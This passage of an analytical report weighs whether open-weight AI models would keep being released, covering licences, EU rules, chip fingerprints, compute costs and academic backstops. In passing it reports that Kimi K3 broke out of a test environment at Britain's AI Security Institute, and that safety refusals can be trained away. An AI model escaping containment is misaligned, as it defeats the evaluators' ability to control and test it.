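| Llama 4 Maverick | No | Meta grants no rights to firms based in the EU |
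| American product built on Llama 4 | It can use the product but not adapt the model | Dependence on the supplier |
| Hy4 | Yes | Tencent describes only text generation, and its sample setup uses eight graphics processors |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Yes | Weaker than the largest models |

The sensible choice is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts images, has an Apache 2.0 licence and can run in compressed form on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning it would not give the firm a model developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, those duties generally apply only when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Fine-tuning the model's 3 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens would use about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any plausible threshold for a model of this kind.

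Under the guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product sold in the Union counts as the model's provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the Union. If the machinery maker sold its customers software built on an unauthorised copy of Llama 4, it could therefore take on Meta's legal duties while having no licence to use the model.

The Stuttgart firm loses little because other developers offer good models without the exclusion. It would lose more if Moonshot excluded the Union from the licence for its next flagship. Suppose that model led the other open ones by as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in November. European firms could still find the file online, but the best open model they were licensed to use would score 13 points lower on the Artificial Analysis index than the one available to their competitors elsewhere.

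### When a regional exclusion could become worldwide closure

Regional exclusions appeal to developers because they limit legal risk without giving up the rest of the audience. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the Union has not offered the model there. Tencent's old terms come closer to meeting that standard than Meta's exclusion, which might not meet it because it allows American firms to sell Llama products to Europeans.

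The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Union's courts, which could disagree with them. If the courts held a developer responsible whenever its weights circulated in Europe, a licence exclusion would no longer protect it, and it could avoid European liability only by keeping the weights private everywhere. Meta and Alibaba would have to take this risk seriously because they do a lot of business in the Union. Moonshot could more easily ignore it, at least until it had European revenue to protect.

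Similar rules in more countries could have the same effect without any such ruling. Each additional exclusion would leave fewer developers able to use and improve the model, which would weaken the company's reason to publish it. A company that already sold access through an API might find one closed product simpler than an open model whose licence excluded many countries. American rules would matter most, because a company that excluded both the United States and the European Union would lose many of the customers it hopes to attract.

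The Commission could also make open releases difficult by demanding safeguards that only a closed service can provide, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a model after an incident. So far the Act allows open models even above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Tencent and Meta have become more willing to license models to Europeans. A first large fine for an open release might make them less willing, especially if the Commission also ordered the developer to withdraw weights that it could no longer recall.

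## Other Chinese developers as successors

If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the capability of the best open models would hardly change at first. Moonshot already publishes the strongest one, and Tencent, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi all released weights in 2026. But several of these companies build on DeepSeek's published designs, and all of them are short of advanced chips and answer to the same export regulator as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Whatever stopped those two from publishing could therefore stop the others too.

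### Whether the others are second-tier

Judging by benchmark scores, other Chinese developers are competitive with DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two best known abroad. In September 2026, models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot all scored above DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on the Artificial Analysis index. By November, V4.1 Flash was slightly ahead of Xiaomi and Z.ai on a newer version of the index, but still well behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without DeepSeek and Alibaba, the top score on the November list would still be 46, and the second-best would fall from 33 to 32.

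Tencent may already have closed that one-point gap. Tencent (2026) reports that Hy4 ranked second among Chinese models on the index in mid-November, which would put it ahead of V4.1 Flash.

The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, because V4.1 Flash is a much smaller and cheaper model than K3.1 Pro. A new full-sized DeepSeek flagship could score much higher, and users would not get that model either if DeepSeek stopped releasing its best models.

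Alibaba's small models might be harder to replace than its flagship. Tencent plans to release the weights of its own economical model, Hy4 flash, but it has 224 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Qwen4-35B-A3B. A hobbyist or small firm could be much worse off without Qwen even if the best open model were as good as before.

### Which chips they have

How long other Chinese developers could keep up depends partly on their chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need an American licence for export to China, and the older Hopper generation is slower. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* identifies the chips behind Chinese models from their published weights. A model's weights start as random numbers, and their pattern depends on how many processing units the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive training, so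 researchers can search for the type of chip that reproduces it. The method correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

| Developer | Chips its newest models match | Estimated number for one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Blackwell | 2,000–3,000 (Kimi K3) |
| Ant Group | Blackwell | 1,100–1,650 (Ling-3.1-flash) |
| MiniMax | Blackwell | 500–600 (M3) |
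| Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | Hopper | – |
| Meituan | No Nvidia fingerprint found | – |
| DeepSeek, for comparison | Blackwell | 2,000–2,500 (V4 Pro) |

These estimates are loose, and the full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The fingerprint also shows only which chip generated the starting numbers. The developer probably trained the model on the same hardware but could have switched.

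The estimate for Kimi K3 implies a certain amount of training compute. A Blackwell chip of this type performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit precision. If 2,500 of them ran for two and a half months (6.6 million seconds) at the 35% efficiency that Unemployment Labs assumes, the total would be

2,500 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (6.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about twice the figure for GLM-5 and fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese runs. Training in 8-bit precision could roughly double it. The same run would take more than 6,000 Hopper chips, which are about 2.5 times slower. A developer without Blackwell chips could still train a model on this scale but would need a much larger cluster or more time.

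### Money, releases and promises

Moonshot has the best open model and a fast-growing business. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that investors recently valued the company at about $50 billion. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, and it aims for $2 billion by the end of the year. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on the day it had promised, but its licence terms have become stricter. 段's *中國AI新創月之暗面推新模型「Kimi K2」 開源高效低價挑戰GPT與Claude* reported that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name. The K3.1 Pro licence also requires larger companies that sell the model as a service to sign a separate agreement.

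Tencent could probably afford to keep publishing its models for longest. Its capital expenditure rose 176% from a year earlier to 52.8 billion yuan ($7.9 billion), according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. Only part of that goes on AI, but Unemployment Labs estimates that the chips for the largest run in its study cost no more than $200 million. Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4 in August and the finished model in November, and it plans a larger Hy5. Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and other services, so it doesn't need to sell access to its models. Meta was in the same position in 2024 but later changed its mind about publishing its models.

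Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has made the clearest promises but has also recently done the most to put them in doubt. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reports that its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a summer memo that the company was "making frontier capabilities as open and widely accessible as possible". Tang also said that for two years Z.ai would not try to make quick money from AI applications. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) has since reported a financing that included about $2 billion from selling shares.

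Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch, as it had said it would, but has given no date for releasing those of GLM-5.4. Z.ai had already begun raising prices with GLM-5.1, according to Xataka. Charging for the newest model before opening it is consistent with Tang's memo, but customers who want to run that model themselves now have to wait.

MiniMax is much smaller, with revenue of $116.6 million and an adjusted net loss of $293 million in the first half of the year (MiniMax, 2026). It had $1.32 billion in cash at the end of June, and The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reports that it raised another HK$16.04 billion (about $2 billion) in July. At the first-half rate of loss, that money would last more than five years, although models the size of M4 will cost more to train and run. MiniMax opened the weights of M3 and, in November,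 those of its image generator H3-Image (etnet, *【ＡＩ】MINIMAX(00100)發布MiniMax H3-Image並開放權重*, 2026). Its promises will be harder to keep with M4, because M4 is its best model and a product it wants to sell.

Xiaomi makes phones, appliances and cars, and can use a free model to improve and advertise them. It therefore depends less on model revenue than Z.ai or MiniMax do, but it could also abandon large open models without damaging its main business. It has already built a competitive one, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on Hopper chips.

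The remaining candidates would matter more if several of these five dropped out. Alibaba owns part of Ant, so Ant might follow its lead. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained its open LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, which could protect it from American controls on Nvidia's chips. StepFun also publishes weights but still appears to use Nvidia's Hopper chips. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025. Its later ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters, and it is unclear whether Baidu would release the weights of a model that large.

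### How much they borrow from DeepSeek

Z.ai's recent models use two of DeepSeek's main inventions. A model processing a long text keeps a record of every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses that record. Z.ai adopted MLA for GLM-5 but had to modify it, as *GLM-5* (2026) describes. In Z.ai's first tests, MLA performed worse than a common alternative. Z.ai closed the gap by changing how it applied Muon, a training algorithm that Moonshot had helped to show works on large models. Z.ai also cut the number of attention heads (units that compare tokens) by a third and made each one larger, because DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip.

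GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 also use DeepSeek's sparse attention. A small indexer compares the current token *t* with each earlier token *s* and gives it a score:

score(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × max(0, *q*ⱼ · *k*ₛ)

Here *q*ⱼ is a list of numbers describing what kind of earlier token is relevant to the current one, *k*ₛ describes the earlier token, and *w*ⱼ is the weight given to each of the indexer's 32 heads. The model then attends only to the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores, which is about 0.2% of a million-token text. *LongStraw* (2026), a study of training on very long texts, found that GLM-5.2's published configuration reduces computation further by running the indexer in only 21 of the model's 78 layers. The other 57 reuse a nearby layer's selections.

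Tencent also borrows designs from other developers. Its Hy4 flash model includes LatentMoE from Nvidia and Engram, a memory design that DeepSeek published in January 2026. Engram accounts for 64 billion of the model's 224 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 closely followed the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, although Moonshot has since developed more of its own methods. MiniMax seems less dependent on other developers' designs, since it built its own form of sparse attention for M3 and a second version for M4.

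If DeepSeek stopped publishing, its competitors would keep everything they had already copied. They would lose access to its next inventions, but probably wouldn't feel the loss straight away. DeepSeek described its sparse attention in 2025, and Z.ai was using it in the first half of 2026. Tencent released Hy4 flash about ten months after the Engram paper. The effect on competitors' models might therefore take up to a year to appear, and Z.ai's work on MLA suggests that competitors could make some improvements themselves.

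DeepSeek could also keep publishing papers while withholding weights, which would do much less damage. Other developers could still learn the main ideas but would find it harder to check them. Researchers would lose more. *SparDA* (2026), for example, froze the weights of GLM-5.1 and trained small additions that predict which tokens the next layer will need. Nobody outside Z.ai could have done this if the weights had been withheld.

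### What they gain from closed models

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation. A developer might ask Claude to complete thousands of programming tasks and then train its own model on the successful answers. This is often cheaper than getting experts to write examples or letting a weaker model find solutions by trial and error.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude, according to Inc. Russia. The accusation came from a government competing with China, and it doesn't establish how much of Kimi K3's performance came from Claude. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, also doesn't replace a strong base model, since a weak one may copy the form of an answer without learning to solve new problems.

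Still, distillation would make it easier for the others to manage without DeepSeek, because they could train on the outputs of whichever model is best. But they would then depend on American companies. Anthropic already bans Chinese developers from using its products. If Anthropic and OpenAI became much better at enforcing such bans, or sold their best models only to selected partners, all the Chinese developers relying on distillation would slow down at about the same time.

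### How they could all stop together

Five possible successors sound like good insurance, but only if they make their decisions separately. Suppose each has a 20% chance of closing its flagship in a given year. If the decisions were independent, the chance that all five would close would be

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one government decision stops them all. The chance that every successor closes is then at least 5%, more than 150 times the chance without that shared risk. The percentages are invented, but for any plausible values the shared risk matters far more than the number of companies.

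The most obvious risk these developers share is the draft rules from China's Ministry of Commerce. Under them, Moonshot and MiniMax would need a licence to publish another model the size of their current flagships. ChinaTalk expects the next large models from Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan to be big enough to need one too. Tencent's Hy4 is far below the size threshold. Z.ai could perhaps stay below it too, because GLM-5.4 uses a looped design that runs text through the same layers several times. Z.ai says the model performs like one with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. But the draft also covers models near the top of global rankings, so a smaller model good enough to replace DeepSeek's could still need a licence.

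If officials approved open releases quickly, sharing a regulator would do little harm. But an incident involving one company could lead officials to change the rules for all of them. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to attack other organisations.

The chip shortage is a slower danger. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. If the United States cut off smuggled chips and foreign data centres, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant would suffer along with DeepSeek. Companies that use only Hopper chips would lose less at first, but they would struggle to catch up with American developers.

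Chinese chips may help. MiniMax says that M4 runs three times as fast on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as Kimi K3.1 does on the GB300, according to The Standard's *MiniMax jumps fourfold on 'most intelligent model', M4 debut*. MiniMax's comparison covers running a finished model, which is easier than training one. M4 also uses chips from T-Head, an Alibaba subsidiary, so MiniMax isn't entirely independent of one of the companies it would be replacing. Moonshot isn't either, because Alibaba is one of its investors.

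Shareholders, like a regulator, could push these companies to stop releasing their best models, though probably at different times for different companies. Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed in Hong Kong since January, and Moonshot may join them in early 2027. MiniMax's gross margin in the first half was only 17.9%, so it has little room to cut prices if other companies host its models more cheaply. Keeping M4's weights closed would remove those competitors. Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* reports BlackRock's warning that widespread use of cheap AI does not necessarily lead to profits.

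So far, investors have not penalized developers for releasing model weights. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, reported a sharp rise in Z.ai's shares after an open release in June. MiniMax's shares were up 27% by midday after it launched M4, whose weights it had promised but not yet released. Investors seem to care more about how good a model is than about whether people can download it. They may become less patient with open releases if growth slows.

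### Why they might keep publishing

Open weights help Chinese developers win customers who would never send their data to China. In TechTarget's July 2025 article *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*, the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran said that open licensing and self-hosting could attract developers and businesses around the world. This seems to have worked. Inc. Russia reports that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending after switching to Kimi and GLM, according to its chief executive. It also reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler tasks.

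A developer earns little from companies that will not use its API if they run the model themselves or rent it from an American host. Moonshot is trying to collect a share from the larger hosts through its newer licence. If that works, it could make money from these companies too, which would be a much better reason than publicity to keep releasing open weights.

Releasing open weights has not stopped these companies from selling access to their models. Z.ai's revenue from its open platform and API grew more than 27 times in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), and MiniMax's comparable revenue grew eightfold. Both started from a small base, and they might have earned more with closed models.

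Publishing may also help with recruiting, because researchers can show outsiders what they have built. This probably matters most to companies like Xiaomi and Meituan, which are less well known for AI. The effect is hard to measure, and a high salary or access to more chips could easily outweigh it.

If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped releasing their best models, the remaining open-weight developers would have more to gain from each release because they could win over those companies' users. But they would also face less competition. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and a clearly better model less than four months later. With fewer rivals, Moonshot could wait to publish each flagship until its replacement was on sale, and might still have the best open model.

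## Companies outside China as successors

If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, people could still download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it would remain the best open model until someone elsewhere released a better one. Thinking Machines and Mistral publish strong models but are well behind Moonshot. Meta, Google and OpenAI have much stronger models than the ones they publish, so whether they released a replacement would depend mostly on whether they wanted to.

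### How far behind their open models are

The table shows the main open models from companies outside China. The scores are from version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, on which K3.1 Pro scores 46.

| Company | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | 594B | 17B | Apache 2.0 | 31 |
| Mistral | Large 4 | 1.1T | 52B | Not announced at launch | 26 |
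| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Mini | 26B | 3B | Apache 2.0 | 20 |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 816B | 42B | Meta's own | not listed |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | 30B | – | Apache 2.0 | well below 20 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | Apache 2.0 | well below 20 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5B | Apache 2.0 | not listed |

Inkling 2 Small is 15 points behind K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro is 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Inkling 2 Small is therefore 26 or 27 points behind the best closed models.

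Coding results give a rough estimate of the gap in months. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares Inkling 2 Small with Moonshot's older Kimi K3 on six tests. Inkling 2 Small wins three, including DeepSWE v1.1 (72.1% against 68.5%), and loses three. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and Inkling 2 Small came out in November, so the best open model from outside China is about four months behind at coding. Thinking Machines Lab chose the tests, and the lag could be longer on other kinds of work.

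The gap looks smaller when people vote. Arena, a site where visitors choose between two anonymous models' answers, gave K3.1 Pro 1683 points for building web pages in late November and Inkling 2 Small 1642, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 41 points corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−41/400)) ≈ 0.56

But voters judge only which web page they prefer, and a model can make attractive pages without being good at long or difficult tasks.

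Replacing Alibaba's small models would be easier. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) says that Inkling 2 Mini runs some of its layers three times, which makes it behave like a larger model. HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場* reports that the model matches Qwen3.8 27B on the Artificial Analysis index and that compressed versions run in 16 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's newer Qwen4-35B-A3B may already have put China back in the lead among small models, but a hobbyist who lost access to future Qwen models would still have a good alternative.

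### Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines is an American start-up led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. VentureBeat's *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product* reported that she had promised a significant open-source component while OpenAI was delaying its own open model. She kept that promise when the company published Inkling on 15 July 2026, Inkling-Small two weeks later, and two Inkling 2 models in November.

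The company can already train on roughly the same scale as Moonshot. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, which implies

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is close to the rough estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁵ for Kimi K3. But Thinking Machines said at launch that Inkling was not the strongest model available, even among open models, so the company may lack experience or good training data more than computing power.

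The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, though a user pointed out in *Apache-2.0 license clarification*, a Hugging Face discussion, that a separate acceptable-use policy also covers the weights.

Thinking Machines Lab has not promised to publish every model. Its policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, describes widening access in stages. A model might first be offered to a small group through an API, then to everyone under monitoring, and eventually have its weights published, but the company can stop at any stage. It followed this approach with Inkling 2 Small, which it offered with closed weights while outside testers finished their work.

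Thinking Machines justified publishing the first Inkling partly on the grounds that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond what other developers' open models already posed. Four outside organisations tested Inkling for problems including misuse, hacking, help with weapons and loss of control. The company also fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests, and found that their dangerous abilities were comparable with those of existing open models.

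Many of the strongest open models were Chinese. If Chinese developers stopped releasing theirs, Thinking Machines could still compare its next models with K3.1 Pro, but it would need a different justification for releasing the first model that clearly surpassed all available weights in hacking or biology. The company recognises that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. Its current policy may therefore help it catch up with the last Chinese releases without committing it to release anything better.

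It could also keep a better model closed and still run its business, because its paid service, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune models on its servers. The company argues that this preserves most of the benefits of openness while letting it monitor users and revoke their access. This might suit a customer who only wanted a customised model, but it would not suit a bank that had to keep its data on its own computers.

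### Mistral

The French company Mistral has published the weights of Large 4. It launched the model as an API preview on 6 October and promised the weights for 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). Mistral later announced the release of the weights on its own site, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that they were on Hugging Face.

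Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% in the preview to 41% in the published version. Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding, but within a week Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, for which it reports a score of 65.7% on the same test. Mistral's narrow lead over DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode, another coding test, is also doubtful. Mistral lists Large 4 at 19.7% and V4.1 Flash at 19.3%, but Thinking Machines gives 28.5% for a version of V4.1 Flash labelled 1017, presumably for 17 October.

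The licence for Mistral Large 4 needs checking before anyone builds on the model. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that the previous Large model had an Apache 2.0 licence, but three days after the launch, Mistral's documentation listed the new one only as "coming soon".

Mistral has made the clearest commitment to future releases. It says it is committed to building "the world's most capable models and releasing them openly", but in 2025 it sold Mistral Medium 3 without publishing the weights. Its main selling point is now "sovereign AI", which gives customers control over models they run themselves. Open weights provide that control, but Mistral could also provide it by delivering the weights privately to paying customers.

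Mistral would be especially important if the United States restricted publication, because an American licensing rule would mainly bind American companies. It might also attract more attention from regulators, because it has made Large 4 better at finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws, while Moonshot and Tencent have reduced their models' hacking abilities. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but people who download the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

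### Nvidia and Reflection AI

Nvidia may have the most durable reason to publish open models. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that wider use of such models can increase demand for Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia can therefore profit from them without charging for access, much as Meta expected to in 2024. If Chinese releases stopped, Nvidia would have even more reason to release models worth running on its hardware.

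Nvidia already publishes its Nemotron models, generally under its own licences, which allow commercial use. It announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest of the third generation, with about 500 billion parameters. In March 2026 it announced the Nemotron Coalition, whose members include Mistral, Thinking Machines, the search company Perplexity and the Indian developer Sarvam. The members plan to pool research, data and computing resources to develop open frontier models.

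The coalition could help smaller developers afford larger training runs, but it also makes them less independent of one another. Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines, which trains on Nvidia's systems, and Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia chips to train Large 4. If Nvidia lost interest in open models, several possible successors might lose support at the same time. Mistral and Thinking Machines also sell their own models and may prefer to keep their best ideas out of a shared model.

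Reflection AI is a more speculative candidate. The American start-up raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models. It plans to publish their weights but keep most of its data and training methods private. The funding makes that plan more credible, but is weaker evidence than the models Mistral and Thinking Machines have already published.

### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta could overtake K3.1 Pro immediately by publishing Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, but it has not promised to open Muse Wonder. Meta's best open model, Muse Spark Open, is much weaker. It does worse than Inkling 2 Small on all five coding tests for which Thinking Machines gives both scores.

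Google similarly keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes the much smaller Gemma models. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking in late November. Google has released several generations of Gemma, so more small open models seem likely, but that record gives little reason to expect it to release Gemini's weights.

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Competition seems to have influenced the decision to release them. Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. But the models OpenAI released were weaker than its best closed ones, and a successor would probably do the same.

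### What they owe to Chinese weights

Thinking Machines and Mistral both say they trained their flagship models from scratch rather than modifying a Chinese model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, found several unusual features in Inkling's design, including short convolutions in every block to combine information from neighbouring tokens.

Inkling still depended partly on Chinese work. In the final phase of training, Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Some of Nvidia's models depended more heavily on it. In July 2025 Nvidia made its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from DeepSeek's R1, so it could not have made them without Chinese weights.

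If Chinese releases stopped, developers could still repeat this work with the old weights, but they would not get better Chinese models to learn from. Closed American models are an awkward substitute because OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using them to train competing models. Meta allows distillation from Muse Spark Open, but that model is weaker than K3.1 Pro at coding. Developers could rely more on reinforcement learning, which improved Large 4 considerably in three weeks, though they might need more computing power to make the same progress without a strong model to copy.

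### Whether they would fill the gap or close

A halt in China would at first make open releases more attractive to developers elsewhere, because companies that use Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek would need a new source of updates. K3.1 Pro would still be recent, so a closed model that was only slightly better would be hard to sell at a high price.

That could change as K3.1 Pro aged. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year running it and would pay another $50,000 a year for each point by which a closed model beat it on the index. The company would pay up to $1.2 million a year for a closed model that scored 50, and $1.7 million for one that scored 60. Better free models from Chinese developers would hold that premium down. Without them, a developer would give up more revenue each time it released the weights of a better model.

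Meta and OpenAI both seem to have become more open recently under pressure from Chinese developers, so they might publish less without that pressure.

Meta's earlier history is the best evidence that companies outside China would keep publishing without Chinese competition, because it released its largest Llama model when that competition was much weaker. But Meta was not selling access to its models then. Nvidia is in a similar position now, so it is more likely than Meta or OpenAI to keep publishing after the competition has gone. Mistral and Thinking Machines are harder to predict because they make money by hosting and customising models, and publishing a model lets other companies sell the same services.

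## Publicly funded and academic models as a backstop

If companies everywhere stopped publishing weights, universities and government-backed institutes would probably carry on, but their models are much weaker. One of the strongest, K2 Horizon, from a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, scores 18 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 with less than a tenth of K2 Horizon's parameters. K3.1 Pro would still be available, so academic and publicly funded models would not advance the open frontier until one of them surpassed it.

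### The projects and their funding

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes the Olmo models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million to build open models for science. NSF said that powerful models had become too expensive for universities to create. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Nvidia supplied $77 million of the total, and a cluster of its B300 chips was running by May. Ai2's largest recent language model is still Olmo 3.1 32B, from December 2025. In October 2026 Ai2 released software for training large mixture-of-experts models, so it may be preparing a larger model.

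The United Arab Emirates backs two projects. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) set up its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025. MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models, that September. The largest has 375 billion parameters, but MBZUAI did not state a budget. The Abu Dhabi company G42 and the American chip maker Cerebras helped with an earlier model, according to Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023, when few open models were larger. It then turned to smaller models, such as the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 of 2025.

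Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer. The European Union's main project of this kind, OpenEuroLLM, started in 2025 with €37.4 million for about 20 organisations.

South Korea runs a contest between companies, with about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) in planned government support. It chose five teams in August 2025 and eliminated some of them in January 2026. Naver, one of the teams eliminated, had broken the rule that teams build their own models by using Alibaba's published weights for the part that processes images. Upstage, which passed that round, has since published Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model.

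### Compute, chips and money

The usual rule of thumb gives the training compute of several of these models. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* lists three training sets with 5.5 trillion, 100 billion and 100 billion tokens. If Ai2 used each of them once, the total is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table converts such figures into chip time and money. As in the earlier Kimi K3 estimate, it assumes a Blackwell chip that performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 35% efficiency. It adds a rental price of $4 per chip-hour. The cost covers only the final training run.

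| Model or threshold | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Months on 1,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 15B | 12T | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 | $1.4 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 32B | 5.7T | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 | $1.4 million |
| Falcon 180B | 180B | 3.5T | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 | $5 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 | $8 million |
| Kimi K3 (estimate) | 104B | – | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 6 | $18 million |
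| Largest Chinese runs (Epoch AI) | – | – | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 | $25 million |
| Threshold in China's draft | – | – | 10²⁶ | 43 | $127 million |

The largest Chinese runs therefore used about three times as much compute as Apertus and 18 times as much as Olmo. K2 Horizon is missing because MBZUAI's announcement gives no token count, but it was probably a smaller run than Kimi K3. With 23 billion active parameters, it would have had to train on about 100 trillion tokens to reach Kimi K3's estimated compute. At a generous estimate of 30 trillion tokens, it would have used 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Apertus.

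The real costs are probably much higher than these. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* reports 2 million hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost $8 million at $4 an hour. That is almost six times the hours implied by the table's assumptions. The extra hours may include failed runs or later training, or the chips may have run well below 35% efficiency. If every run exceeded the table's assumptions by the same factor, the largest Chinese runs would have cost nearly $150 million each, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $740 million.

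Developers also spend a lot of computing power before the final run. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work. If only 18% of the computing budget pays for the final model, a $25 million run implies a total of

$25 million ÷ 0.18 ≈ $140 million

The same calculation gives about $700 million for a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. Upstage's hours may already include experiments, so applying both adjustments would be wrong. Ai2's whole award would therefore cover roughly one attempt at a model as large as the biggest Chinese ones and leave almost nothing for staff or four more years of research.

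Money for chips would not be enough. Apertus used nearly six times as much compute as Olmo 3, yet Ai2 says Olmo 3 beats it at reasoning, comprehension and handling long texts, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Thinking Machines has trained a model close to Kimi K3's scale and still trails Moonshot. A public laboratory would also need people who can prepare the data and run the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, and companies are hiring the same people.

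### How many months they are behind

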